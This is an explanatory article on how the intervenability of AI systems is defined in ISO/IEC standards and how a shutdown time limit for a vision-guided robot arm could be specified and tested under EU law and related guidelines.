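# Intervenability of AI systems: shutdown time limits and how they are specified and tested

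## Background: quality models, requirements and the half-second example

Intervenability is how well the person operating an AI system can step in before the system causes harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) list it in their joint software quality standards, alongside more familiar qualities such as reliability and security. The standards describe intervenability but set no figure for it, so a company that wants to hold a product to it has to write its own requirement and devise its own test.

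One example is a factory robot arm that picks metal parts out of a bin. A camera photographs the bin, a neural network (a program that has learned from example images instead of following hand-written rules) estimates where the parts are, and the arm moves to the location the network selects. A worker loads trays nearby, within reach of a stop button. The specification for this robot cell (the arm and the space around it) includes the requirement "the system shall reach a safe state within 0.5 seconds of a stop command". The half second is only illustrative, and another cell might need a shorter limit or allow a longer one.

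### Quality models and the SQuaRE family

A requirement for "high quality" is too vague to test. A quality model divides quality into named properties, called quality characteristics, and divides most of those into narrower sub-characteristics. For instance, reliability is a characteristic, and one of its sub-characteristics is availability, which concerns whether the product is running and usable when someone needs it. The customer, developer and tester can then use the same list to decide which properties matter for the product and how much of each they need.

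For software, the usual list of quality characteristics is ISO/IEC 25010. The current edition, *Product quality model*, came out in November 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its stated uses include drawing up requirements, checking that none are missing, setting test objectives and identifying acceptance criteria. It covers hardware and data as well as software, so it applies to both the vision program and the computer that drives the arm. The model has nine characteristics, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a reference page for software architects, describes each in a line. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the list for AI systems.

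| Characteristic | In plain words | Sub-characteristics added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Doing what users need | Functional adaptability |
| Performance efficiency | Speed, and economy with computing power, memory and energy | Environmental sustainability (draft second edition) |
| Compatibility | Working alongside other products and exchanging data with them | None |
| Interaction capability | Ease of operation by the people who use it | User controllability, transparency |
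| Reliability | Performing without failure for a stated period | Robustness |
| Security | Protecting data and withstanding attack | Intervenability |
| Maintainability | Ease of repair and change | None |
| Flexibility | Adapting to new equipment or surroundings | None |
| Safety | Avoiding harm to people, property and the environment | None |

Both standards belong to the SQuaRE family (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), numbered 25000 to 25099. One group of documents in the family contains the quality models. Other groups contain the mathematical definitions of measures, the method for writing requirements and the method for evaluating a finished product. Numbers from 25050 upwards are for extensions to particular technologies, including AI. Because measures and requirements are covered separately, a quality model can describe a property at length without giving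 a numerical value for it.

A list of this kind is useful mostly because it reminds people of requirements they might overlook. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), teams that build machine-learning software still largely confine their tests to the model's performance. They leave out requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as throughput or resource consumption, and the product then fails at integration or in operation. In the robot cell, a team might measure precisely how often the network finds the part but never time how long the arm takes to stop.

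### Why AI systems have a model of their own

ISO/IEC (2023) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems*, in June 2023. Its introduction lists four ways in which AI systems can differ from ordinary software: they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, be probabilistic, and adapt during operation.

Three of the four clearly apply to the robot arm. Nobody approves each grasp before the arm moves, glare and dust spoil some of the images, and the network's outputs are estimates, so some will be wrong however well it is trained. The fourth, adaptation, matters only if the factory lets the network keep learning after installation, in which case earlier test results describe a system that has since changed. In its summary of the standard, ISO gives a simpler contrast with conventional software, stating that AI systems do not always produce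 the same output for the same input. This is slightly too simple for the robot arm, because a network that has stopped learning will usually return the same output for the same image. Its outputs still vary in practice because the parts in the bin shift, so the camera rarely captures the same image twice.

The standard therefore treats correctness differently for AI systems. In the general model, a product either gives accurate results or falls short. For AI systems, ISO/IEC notes that "a certain error rate is expected in their outputs" and calls for careful measurement of both correct and incorrect outputs. The acceptable error rate depends on the task. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision system that estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from camera images. An expert set an acceptable range for each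 test image, and the system met its correctness requirement if its estimates fell within that range for at least 70% of the images.

That may be good enough for planning where to put cargo. When an arm works next to a worker's hands, the errors that training cannot remove need another defence, such as a person who can stop the arm. ISO/IEC makes the same connection when it says that user controllability helps where "unexpected behaviour cannot be completely avoided". User controllability is a related property that covers timely intervention whether or not there is a threat of harm. Conventional machines had stop buttons long before AI, and they go wrong too, but when one moves to the wrong place, something has usually broken or someone has made a programming mistake. A vision-guided arm can move to the wrong place even when every component is working as its makers intended.

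ISO/IEC 25059, the AI model, came out five months before the current edition of ISO/IEC 25010, the general model, so it extends the 2011 edition, which had no safety characteristic. A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 will bring the two models into line. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated a draft as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, and voting closed on 12 March 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* lists a final draft as the coming replacement. The draft put to the vote keeps the 2023 definition of intervenability word for word and leaves it under security, even though the general model now has a safety characteristic.

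### From a characteristic to an acceptance criterion

To pass or fail a robot on intervenability, a tester first needs a quality measure, which is a quantity, obtained in a stated way, that shows how far the product has the characteristic. For the robot arm, that quantity is shutdown time, the time from the stop command to the confirmed safe state. The tester then needs a threshold, the value that separates pass from fail, which here is 0.5 seconds. An acceptance criterion combines the threshold with everything else needed to reach a verdict: the conditions, the test method and the decision rule. For the robot cell, the criterion might require a shutdown time of 0.5 seconds or less in every one of 100 stops, with the arm at full speed and carrying its heaviest part. A timer would start when the button is pressed and end when a sensor confirms the safe state.

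Albertini and colleagues show how to turn a vague need into a numerical requirement. For example, a bank's wish that its fraud detector "must not miss many fraudulent cases" becomes a requirement that it catch at least 95% of actual frauds, a measure called recall. They call such a minimum a lower specification limit. Measures for which smaller values are better, such as false alarms or shutdown times, have an upper specification limit instead.

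They then add a decision rule, because a result from one test sample is only an estimate. The tester draws 1,000 new samples from the test data, with replacement, and calculates the result for each. The spread of those results gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the system's true performance. For a lower limit the tester then works out an index:

index = (mean − limit) / (mean − lower end of the interval)

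An index value below 1 means the system does not consistently meet the requirement, and a value above 2 counts as excellent. For example, if the mean recall is 89% with an interval from 87% to 91%, and the limit is 88%, the mean passes, but the system fails because the index is (89 − 88) / (89 − 87) = 0.5.

The rule's usefulness depends on the quantity it is applied to. If 90 of the arm's 100 test stops take 0.3 seconds and the other ten take 0.8, the mean is 0.35 seconds. The matching index for an upper limit of 0.5 seconds is then about 5, well into the excellent range. Yet one stop in ten is late, and the worker's hand may be in the way when that happens. A criterion based on the share of stops within the limit, much like the cargo-deck criterion for images, would show the problem. A stricter criterion requiring every stop to be within the limit would also show it.

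### Harm, hazard and the safe state

The rest of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury (such as a crushed finger) or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm, even when the room is empty. A hazardous situation occurs when someone or something is exposed to a hazard, as when the worker leans into the arm's reach.

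The operator is the person who runs the system and has the means to intervene, in this case the worker with the button. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 also uses a wider term, controller, for any authorised person or outside agent that exercises control. A light curtain that halts the arm when someone crosses a beam could reasonably count as a controller. CEN's text uses the term control point for the part of the system's interface where control takes effect, and it includes a switch as an example, so the stop button is a control point.

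A safe state is a condition of the system in which the hazard in question is absent or acceptably controlled, for example the arm at a standstill with no power to its motors. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public often takes it to mean protection from all hazards. A motionless arm may still have a sharp gripper or a hot motor, and the half-second requirement covers either only if its description of the safe state includes it.

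The same guide ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should first remove the hazard through the design itself, for example with a lighter and slower arm, then add guards and protective devices, and then inform the user. The guide lists emergency stop equipment as a complementary measure that "might have to be implemented" as well, so even a fast stop button does not replace a safety fence.

### Where the standards leave the number open

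ISO/IEC 25059 contains no time limit for intervenability. It lets the extent of intervenability depend on the scenarios in which people may use the system. Its companion on testing, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems*, which ISO/IEC (2024) issued as TS 25058, also sets no limit because, according to its introduction, exact measurements and thresholds vary with the nature of each system. Under user controllability, the guidance recommends checking how long a control function takes to complete, particularly for systems in risky environments, but it gives no figure with which a tester could compare the robot's stopping time.

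This is sensible, because no single number would suit a robot arm, a credit-scoring program and a hospital's triage software. But it leaves a lot of work to each project, and researchers have complained about that. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (Hamdani, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from January 2020 to January 2026 and sorted them by the main problem each one reported. The largest group, 13 studies, concerned the limits of existing quality models, and the complaints about ISO/IEC 25059 included missing metrics, thresholds and test methods. These complaints may be somewhat overstated, since most of those 13 studies proposed an improved or new model and had a reason to find fault with the old one. But Albertini and colleagues, who build on the standard rather than trying to replace it, also conclude that industry cannot apply it without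 first defining metrics and thresholds. Ready-made examples are scarce as well. The intervenability entry in arc42's open catalogue of sample quality requirements contains none.

ISO's revision of the evaluation guidance may close part of the gap. The new document will contain quality measures for AI systems, though the project was still at an early stage in mid-2026. An agreed measure would settle how to time a stop, but the people who know the arm and the layout of the cell would probably still set the permitted time.

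Whoever approves the robot cell against its half-second limit therefore has to know what property of the system the number measures, where the number comes from, and what passing the test shows about the worker's safety.

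## What intervenability means

The half-second limit puts a number on intervenability, which ISO/IEC (2023) defines as the "degree to which an operator can intervene" in an AI system's operation "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". Almost every phrase of this definition leaves something for whoever writes a requirement to decide, and a limit on shutdown time settles only some of these choices.

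### The definition, phrase by phrase

"Degree" means that a robot cell can have more or less intervenability, in several ways. A cell that stops in 0.3 seconds is better than one that takes 0.8, and a cell with a stop button on every side is better than one with a single button by the door. The evaluation guidance in TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) suggests that testers check four aspects of a control function: duration, correctness (the system obeys a correct instruction and stays as it is when it receives an incorrect one), reliability (the function still works when something else has gone wrong) and the number of operations the person has to carry out. The guidance lists these under user controllability, but they suit a stop command just as well. A stop function that takes 0.3 seconds but sits behind a locked screen would pass a test of shutdown time and still be almost useless to the worker.

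ISO/IEC 25059 has no separate entry for "operator". In the robot cell, the word most naturally means the worker with the button. In the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an operator is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The firm that imported the arm may therefore be an operator in law, even though none of its staff are near the button. The definition of intervenability concerns what the operator can do, so the cell has less intervenability at night if nobody has shown the night shift where the button is. A requirement for the cell should therefore say which people it means, where they stand and what training they have.

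Besides stopping the arm, the worker might intervene by slowing it, rejecting a grasp before it happens or steering the arm by hand. The technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), also allows for control through functions not designed for that purpose. For example, the worker could set the number of parts still to pick to zero, and the arm would halt after its current grasp. The half-second requirement applies only to the stop command, so a cell could meet it without offering any other way to intervene.

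An intervention is timely if it fits between the start of the hazardous condition and the harm that condition would cause. It includes the time the worker takes to notice the danger, decide to act and press the button, whereas shutdown time starts only at the press. Suppose the arm turns towards the worker's hand and will reach it in 1.2 seconds. If the worker needs 0.9 seconds to notice and press, and the arm takes the full 0.5 seconds to stop, the intervention takes 1.4 seconds and the worker is injured even though the cell met its requirement.

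The last phrase, "harm or hazard", is slightly awkward, because the moving arm is a hazard even in an empty room, and preventing that hazard would mean never switching the arm on. The drafters probably meant that an operator should be able to act before anyone is exposed to danger, or at the latest before anyone is hurt. The phrase also limits intervenability to actions meant to prevent harm or hazard. Stopping the arm before it smashes the camera counts, because harm includes damage to property, but sending it back for a part it has dropped does not.

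### Observing the system and making it safe

In clause 5.7 of the standard, ISO/IEC explains that the key to intervenability is making it possible to observe the system's state and to move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. Shutdown time measures how long that move takes, but gives almost no information about how well people can observe the state. Observation matters because a worker who cannot tell that the arm is going to the wrong place has no reason to stop it.

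ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes three ways to observe a system. A person can request the values of its internal parameters, receive signals that it sends, or watch what it physically does. The worker in the robot cell mostly relies on watching, which gives no warning that the neural network has chosen a wrong target until the arm visibly turns. By then, part of the available time has gone. A screen or lamp that showed the chosen target before each movement would give the worker more time, even if the arm stopped no faster.

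The same document strictly defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe. ISO/IEC separates this from whether the system is working properly, and gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted a risk of default, which is a failure but does not make the system unsafe. For the robot, an unsafe state without a failure matters more, since the camera, network and motors can all operate as specified while the arm moves towards a hand.

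ISO/IEC also warns that designers may be unable to list every state of a system built with deep learning (neural networks with many layers), because they cannot fully determine its possible outputs in advance. This is a good reason to make the stop command independent of the network, since a stop that works only when the software detects a problem would fail in situations nobody had foreseen.

Clause 5.7 then compares intervenability with operability, the degree to which a system has attributes that make it possible to operate and control. ISO/IEC associates operability with the user interface and calls intervenability "more fundamental from a quality perspective", because its purpose is to prevent harm. This priority seems right, since a clumsy touchscreen wastes the worker's time, but a worker can lose a finger if there is no stop function. Intervenability still depends partly on the interface.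 The worker needs at least a button, and a button that looks like three others beside it makes the cell harder to operate and to stop.

### How it differs from related properties

User controllability is the concept most similar to intervenability, but its definition refers to a user instead of an operator and does not require any threat of harm. For example, the worker's ability to make the arm fill the left tray before the right one is user controllability, even though no danger is involved.

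ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, defines controllability as the property of a system that allows a controller, meaning a person or another outside agent, to intervene in the system's functioning. TS 8200 adopts this meaning, and ISO/IEC sets two conditions for achieving it. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must be able to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. These conditions closely match the two abilities in clause 5.7, but they include no deadline or reference to harm. ISO/IEC also distinguishes controllability, which is more about the functions that allow for control, from user controllability, which it associates with the interface.

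TS 8200 treats time mainly as part of the cost of control, which also includes space, energy, material and effects on the surroundings. Before a technician can steer the arm by hand, the vision program has to give up control of it. TS 8200 calls this handover a transfer of control and separates it from any command the technician then gives. Ideally, according to TS 8200, a transfer keeps each part of the cost within reasonable limits and interrupts the system and the controller as little as possible. A stop button is quick partly because the worker can halt the arm without taking charge of it, so hardly any handover is needed.

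Fail-safe behaviour means that a system goes to a safe state without an operator's help when something in it fails. Brakes that clamp when the power goes off are a common example. Because a failure triggers this behaviour, it may do nothing when a system without any fault does something dangerous.

Human oversight is the broadest of these terms, and people use it inconsistently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed writing on management and AI and found that it often confuses "oversight" with "control". They propose using "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the event or work on policy and governance. Under these definitions, pressing the stop button is control, and a weekly meeting to review the stops is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if there is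 also some means of control, and ISO/IEC similarly calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes under human oversight mechanisms that help a person decide "if, when and how to intervene" or stop the system, so the legal term covers much of what Manheim and Homewood call control.

The table gives a case for each property in which the robot cell has it and still lacks intervenability.

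| Property | What it concerns | Where it parts from intervenability |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | Timely and appropriate intervention by a user, for any purpose | The worker can quickly change the order of the trays, but the stop button is broken |
| Operability | Attributes that enable operation and control | The touchscreen is clear and pleasant to use, but the arm takes three seconds to stop |
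| Controllability | A person or outside agent can observe the state and change it | A technician can take over the arm, but only after a ten-second login |
| Fail-safe behaviour | The system makes itself safe when something fails | The brakes clamp in a power cut, but nobody can stop a fault-free arm that is moving towards a hand |
| Human oversight, in Manheim and Homewood's sense | Review after the event, policy and governance | A supervisor studies every near miss, but the worker has no button |

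### Its place under security

In the draft second edition that CEN circulated, intervenability remains under security, listed last after confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation (proof that an action took place), accountability, authenticity and resistance. The new safety characteristic covers operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Intervenability seems to belong with these, next to fail safe, because its definition ends with the prevention of harm.

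Classifying intervenability under security makes some sense, because someone who breaks into a robot's software might block the stop command. ISO/IEC TS 8200 also lists security among the possible reasons why a system can no longer receive or carry out instructions. But most causes of a slow stop, such as worn brakes or an overloaded computer, have nothing to do with attackers. With this classification, a company that assigns each quality characteristic to a department may make its computer security staff responsible for a robot arm's stopping time, although they probably have no experience measuring brakes.

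In both editions, automatic devices can count towards user controllability. The explanation in the 2023 edition refers to "a human or another external agent", which the draft second edition replaces with "controller". The definition of intervenability mentions only an operator. The 2023 edition remains the published one; ISO still listed the second edition as under development in mid-2026, and CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

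### The data-protection sense

"Intervenability" had an established meaning in data protection before ISO/IEC applied the word to AI systems. German specialists including Martin Rost, Kirsten Bock and Marit Hansen developed a set of protection goals for personal data by adding transparency, intervenability and unlinkability to the three traditional goals of information security (confidentiality, integrity and availability). Unlinkability means that nobody can combine data collected for separate purposes. Intervenability means that data subjects (the people the data describes) and the organisation responsible for the processing can correct or erase personal data, or halt its processing. Data-protection law calls this organisation the controller, a term that has a different meaning in TS 8200.

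This background may explain why intervenability is beside confidentiality and integrity in the AI model, although clause 5.7 gives no reason for placing it there.

The data-protection sense is useful because it gives power to the people a system affects, whether or not they run it. If the robot's camera also records faces, the worker can object as a data subject, and so can a visitor who has no access to the controls. ISO/IEC's definition covers only the operator, so a robot cell could score well on it even if a visitor who sees the danger first has no way to stop the arm.

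Shutdown time is a poor measure of this kind of intervenability. The deadline for stopping the processing of someone's images is usually much longer than a shutdown time limit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a person's request. Completeness also matters. If a company deletes the worker's images from its main database in half a second but leaves copies in a backup and a training set, it has not done what the worker asked.

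### Intervention as a temporary change

Thomas Herrmann, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, uses the word in a way that conflicts more directly with the half-second requirement. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) builds on a 2017 article in which he and Albrecht Schmidt defined an intervention as a user action that temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process. The automation then takes over again. Herrmann argues that an emergency stop does not provide this kind of intervention, because it ends the process and may require an awkward restart.

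One of Herrmann's examples is the brake assistant in a truck. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake even though the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch the assistant off where this happens and sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes an intervention button that would suspend the assistant for a preset time. The assistant would then switch itself back on and signal that it had done so.

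Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, and in particular by how much planning they involve. For processes that run continuously, such as driving or heating a house, the levels are:

1. Interrupting the process for a while. A driver halts a self-parking car until a group of children has passed.
2. Taking over detailed control, for example to steer past a construction site.
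3. Changing data, thresholds or rules for the present situation. A driver has the car go more slowly through beautiful scenery.
4. Making such a change as an experiment. A householder raises the threshold for a heating alarm to see whether the alarm was necessary.
5. Making a change for a future period, such as less garden watering over the next few days.
6. Influencing several processes while allowing for side effects. A householder delays several appliances until there is enough sun for the solar panels.

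A parallel set of levels covers individual decisions. At level 1, for instance, a warehouse manager holds back the AI's order until a storm has passed. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them in experiments. Herrmann knows of single features, such as the party button on a heating system, but of no complete interface designed for all these kinds of intervention, so there would have been little to test the levels on.

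ISO/IEC's definition would count an emergency stop as an intervention, which is surely right for a robot arm. But as Herrmann points out, people tend to avoid the emergency stop because it can mean a costly interruption, and they let the process run. If a stop in the robot cell means a ten-minute restart, the worker may hesitate when the arm moves strangely, and a one-second hesitation is twice as long as the requirement allows for the stop itself. A pause function that let the worker resume at once would encourage earlier intervention, even if it were no faster than the emergency stop.

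Automatic resumption is more doubtful for the robot cell. The truck driver suspends a safety device, so turning it back on after a preset time restores protection. But the worker suspends the hazard itself, and the arm might restart after 30 seconds while the worker's hand is still in the bin. Herrmann's first level also includes waiting until the situation has changed, as with the children and the parking car. This suits the robot better because the worker decides when it is safe to continue.

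At level 1, a tester could use shutdown time to measure how long the arm takes to pause, but would also need to check that the arm resumes correctly and that everyone nearby knows whether it is paused or running. At level 2, the relevant time is how long the worker takes to gain control. From level 3 upwards, the system need not stop, so shutdown time doesn't affect whether the intervention works.

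### Hard cases

If the arm never does anything dangerous, nobody has a reason to press the stop button, but the cell can still have high intervenability because the definition concerns what the operator can do. Suppose instead that the arm does become dangerous, but the worker is facing the trays and has no way of knowing. The cell would pass a shutdown test, because the button is within reach and works in 0.3 seconds. Yet clause 5.7 makes observation half of the key to intervenability, and on that reading the cell has little of it. Manheim and Homewood describe a related problem with putting a "human in the loop", an arrangement in which a person approves or supervises an automated process. Some organisations include the person only as a formality, in a system that wasn't built to use that person's judgement. A worker with a button and no information would be in much the same position.

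The light curtain is an automatic cut-out that halts the arm with no operator involved. It probably protects the worker better than the button does, because it works without anyone noticing the danger first. It can count as a controller under TS 8200 and so adds to the cell's controllability, but it adds nothing to intervenability, which requires an operator under ISO/IEC 25059. It is simpler to accept that a cell can be safe with very little intervenability than to avoid this result by redrawing the system's boundary, which would not change how the light curtain works. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about a production line with a human quality inspector, which a company can describe as either one system or two. They also mention fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for human oversight, so engineers build in strict limits that the machine enforces automatically. Because the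 light curtain does not involve the operator, the tester should time it separately from the button and should not report a fast automatic stop as evidence that the worker can intervene.

Sometimes the stop itself causes harm. If the arm has trapped a hand against the side of the bin, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. If the gripper needs power to hold a heavy part, cutting the power may drop it on someone's foot, which is one reason engineers distinguish between stops that remove power at once and stops that brake first. Under the definition in TS 8200, neither arm has reached a safe state, however quickly it stopped, because its state has unwanted consequences. ISO/IEC also counts control as effective only if its side effects are acceptable, and warns that some side effects are irreversible. This case shows why clause 5.7 lets the extent of intervenability depend on the scenario.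 The safe state may be a standstill when a free hand is near a moving arm, but a trapped hand may require the arm to back away, and the half-second requirement would need a separate description of the safe state for that scenario.

Finally, a system may stop quickly without showing that it has stopped. Suppose the arm comes to rest 0.3 seconds after the worker presses the button, but looks the same as when it is waiting for the next camera image. The worker cannot tell whether it is safe to reach into the bin. In TS 8200, ISO/IEC classes uncertain states as unsafe. This is reasonable even when the arm is in fact motionless with its power off, because the worker has to act on what is visible, and a wrong guess could lead to an injury. If a lamp confirms the stop only after 0.9 seconds, the shutdown time is therefore 0.9 seconds, and the cell fails its half-second limit.

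## What laws and standards require of a stop

The half-second limit for the robot cell comes from the company's own specification. European law requires a means of stopping such a machine, and several standards and guides describe how a stop should behave, but none of the main texts gives a maximum time.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices.

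Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under paragraph 4(e), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". This applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a provider has some room to argue about what a given system needs.

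ISO/IEC's definition of intervenability includes the words "in a timely manner", but paragraph 4(e) of Article 14 has no equivalent. A robot arm that took ten seconds to halt safely would fit its wording. Time matters only indirectly, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health and safety. A ten-second stop would be unlikely to do that near a worker's hands, but an inspector would have to argue from the article's purpose because it sets no time limit. The wording is stricter than a time limit in one respect, since a fast halt that leaves a hand trapped does not leave the system in a safe state. However, the Act does not define a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, lists what counts as a safe state among the questions that stop requirements rarely answer,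 along with who may stop a system and who is accountable if nobody does so in time.

Paragraph 4(e) is not yet binding. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reasons were delays with the supporting standards and the national authorities.

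Some systems will be exempt from the requirement for longer. A provider that has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore lack a stop function for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

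A provider would normally show compliance by following a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the matching legal requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) mentions a trustworthiness framework among the standards then being developed to guide tests of human oversight. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the only published harmonised standard concerned quality management, and the others were still in development. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have no agreed European test for a stop function.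 The finished standard may well contain no time limit either, because it has to serve recruitment software as well as medical devices.

### The robot arm and machinery law

Article 14 will not apply directly to the robot arm, even in 2028. Machinery was originally in Section A of Annex I, which lists products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply in full. The Digital Omnibus moved it to Section B, where little more than the classification rule and the Act's closing articles apply. In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant requirements for high-risk systems. It will add them through delegated acts, which are secondary rules it adopts under powers granted by a law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Some version of the stop requirement should therefore apply to robot makers, perhaps in different words.

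It is unclear whether the new rules will cover the bin-picking network. They concern high-risk AI, which in machinery mostly means safety components. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A network that detects people and slows the arm clearly qualifies. The bin-picking network chooses where to grasp, and according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text), AI intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function. But a bad choice could send the arm towards a hand, which seems to meet the definition's second condition. The maker could respond that the light curtain would stop the arm first, so a wrong grasp endangers nobody.

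The arm needs a stop device whatever the answer. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The stop command must stay in effect until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. These rules continue those of the older Machinery Directive and apply whether or not a machine uses AI. The regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

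The regulation also adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as the machine operates, where the machine is designed to work with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.
- Safety software must allow the recording of data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
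- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

The requirement that people can correct the machine at all times is the closest of these to intervenability, although it covers whether correction is available, not how fast it works. The requirement on planned actions is about observation, and a lamp showing the arm's chosen target would help meet it.

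These additions clearly apply if the factory lets the vision network keep learning, but it is less certain that they apply once training has ended. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* interprets "self-evolving behaviour" broadly, so a pre-trained model may qualify if it shows adaptive behaviour during operation. Intertek sells testing and certification, so a broad reading would bring it more work. Still, a maker who assumes that the additions cover only models that keep learning could find late in a project that an authority disagrees.

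EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that machine makers also have no harmonised machinery standards on AI, but must still meet the essential safety requirements. The Digital Omnibus lets them use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but CEN and CENELEC have not yet finished the one that covers human oversight.

### What a tester can take from TS 25058

TS 25058, the voluntary guidance that leaves thresholds to each project, includes intervenability among the properties to evaluate. For many of the older sub-characteristics, such as recoverability, ISO/IEC refers testers to ISO/IEC 25023, a 2016 standard with quality measures for ordinary software and systems. No such set of measures exists yet for the properties that the AI quality model added.

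To prepare a test under the ISO/IEC guidance on user controllability, the tester needs a running system with its control functions in place, test items written for those functions, and tools that can issue commands and calculate measures such as response latency, the delay before the system reacts. The guidance also suggests fault injection, or causing failures on purpose to see whether the control function still works. In the robot cell, the tester could cut the camera feed or overload the vision computer and then press the stop button.

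In its guidance on time behaviour, a part of performance efficiency, ISO/IEC also advises organisations to check whether training and everyday operation compete for the same computing resources. If the arm's stop signal passes through the computer that retrains the network each night, the arm might stop in 0.3 seconds during a daytime test but take much longer during retraining.

In July 2025 ISO registered the planned replacement as a full International Standard. It will contain quality measures, and the working group has prepared a draft, but the project's public description does not include a measure for intervenability. The group also has to follow the revision of ISO/IEC 25059, because the measures must match the properties defined there.

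### The Fraunhofer criteria

A German assessment catalogue is more specific about how a stop should behave. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, wrote it for developers and auditors, mostly at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. The German original appeared in July 2021, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The assessor works out how much protection the application needs, analyses the risks, sets criteria and then examines the measures taken to meet them. The chapter on autonomy and control contains four criteria for a stop function:

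1. The stop takes priority over other functions. If the network sends a new target just as the worker presses the button, the arm has to stop.
2. The stop remains active until someone resets it. The arm may not start again because a new camera image has arrived.
3. A reset requires explicit confirmation, so a worker who merely lets go of the button does not restart the arm.
4. The developer analyses the situations in which a shutdown may occur and its side effects, such as a dropped part or a conveyor that keeps delivering parts to a motionless arm.

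The first three criteria closely resemble the emergency stop rules in machinery law, and a tester can check them with simple pass-or-fail tests. The fourth needs judgement, because nobody can prove that a list of side effects is complete. A cell could satisfy all four criteria and still take three seconds to stop. An arm that stopped in 0.3 seconds and then resumed on its own would pass the half-second test but fail the second criterion, which also rules out the automatic resumption that Herrmann proposes.

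### The United States and developers' own commitments

No federal law in the United States requires AI systems to have a stop function. According to Perez, state AI laws impose duties such as reporting, assessment and disclosure, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, has not passed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommends in its voluntary risk framework that organisations have ways to override or deactivate AI systems that behave contrary to their intended use, but it sets no time limit for doing so.

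California's SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2024. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the capability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", defined as ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, much as the Fraunhofer catalogue requires an analysis of side effects. It set no numerical time limit for "promptly", but it specified how much had to stop, at least for copies the developer controlled, much more clearly than Article 14 does.

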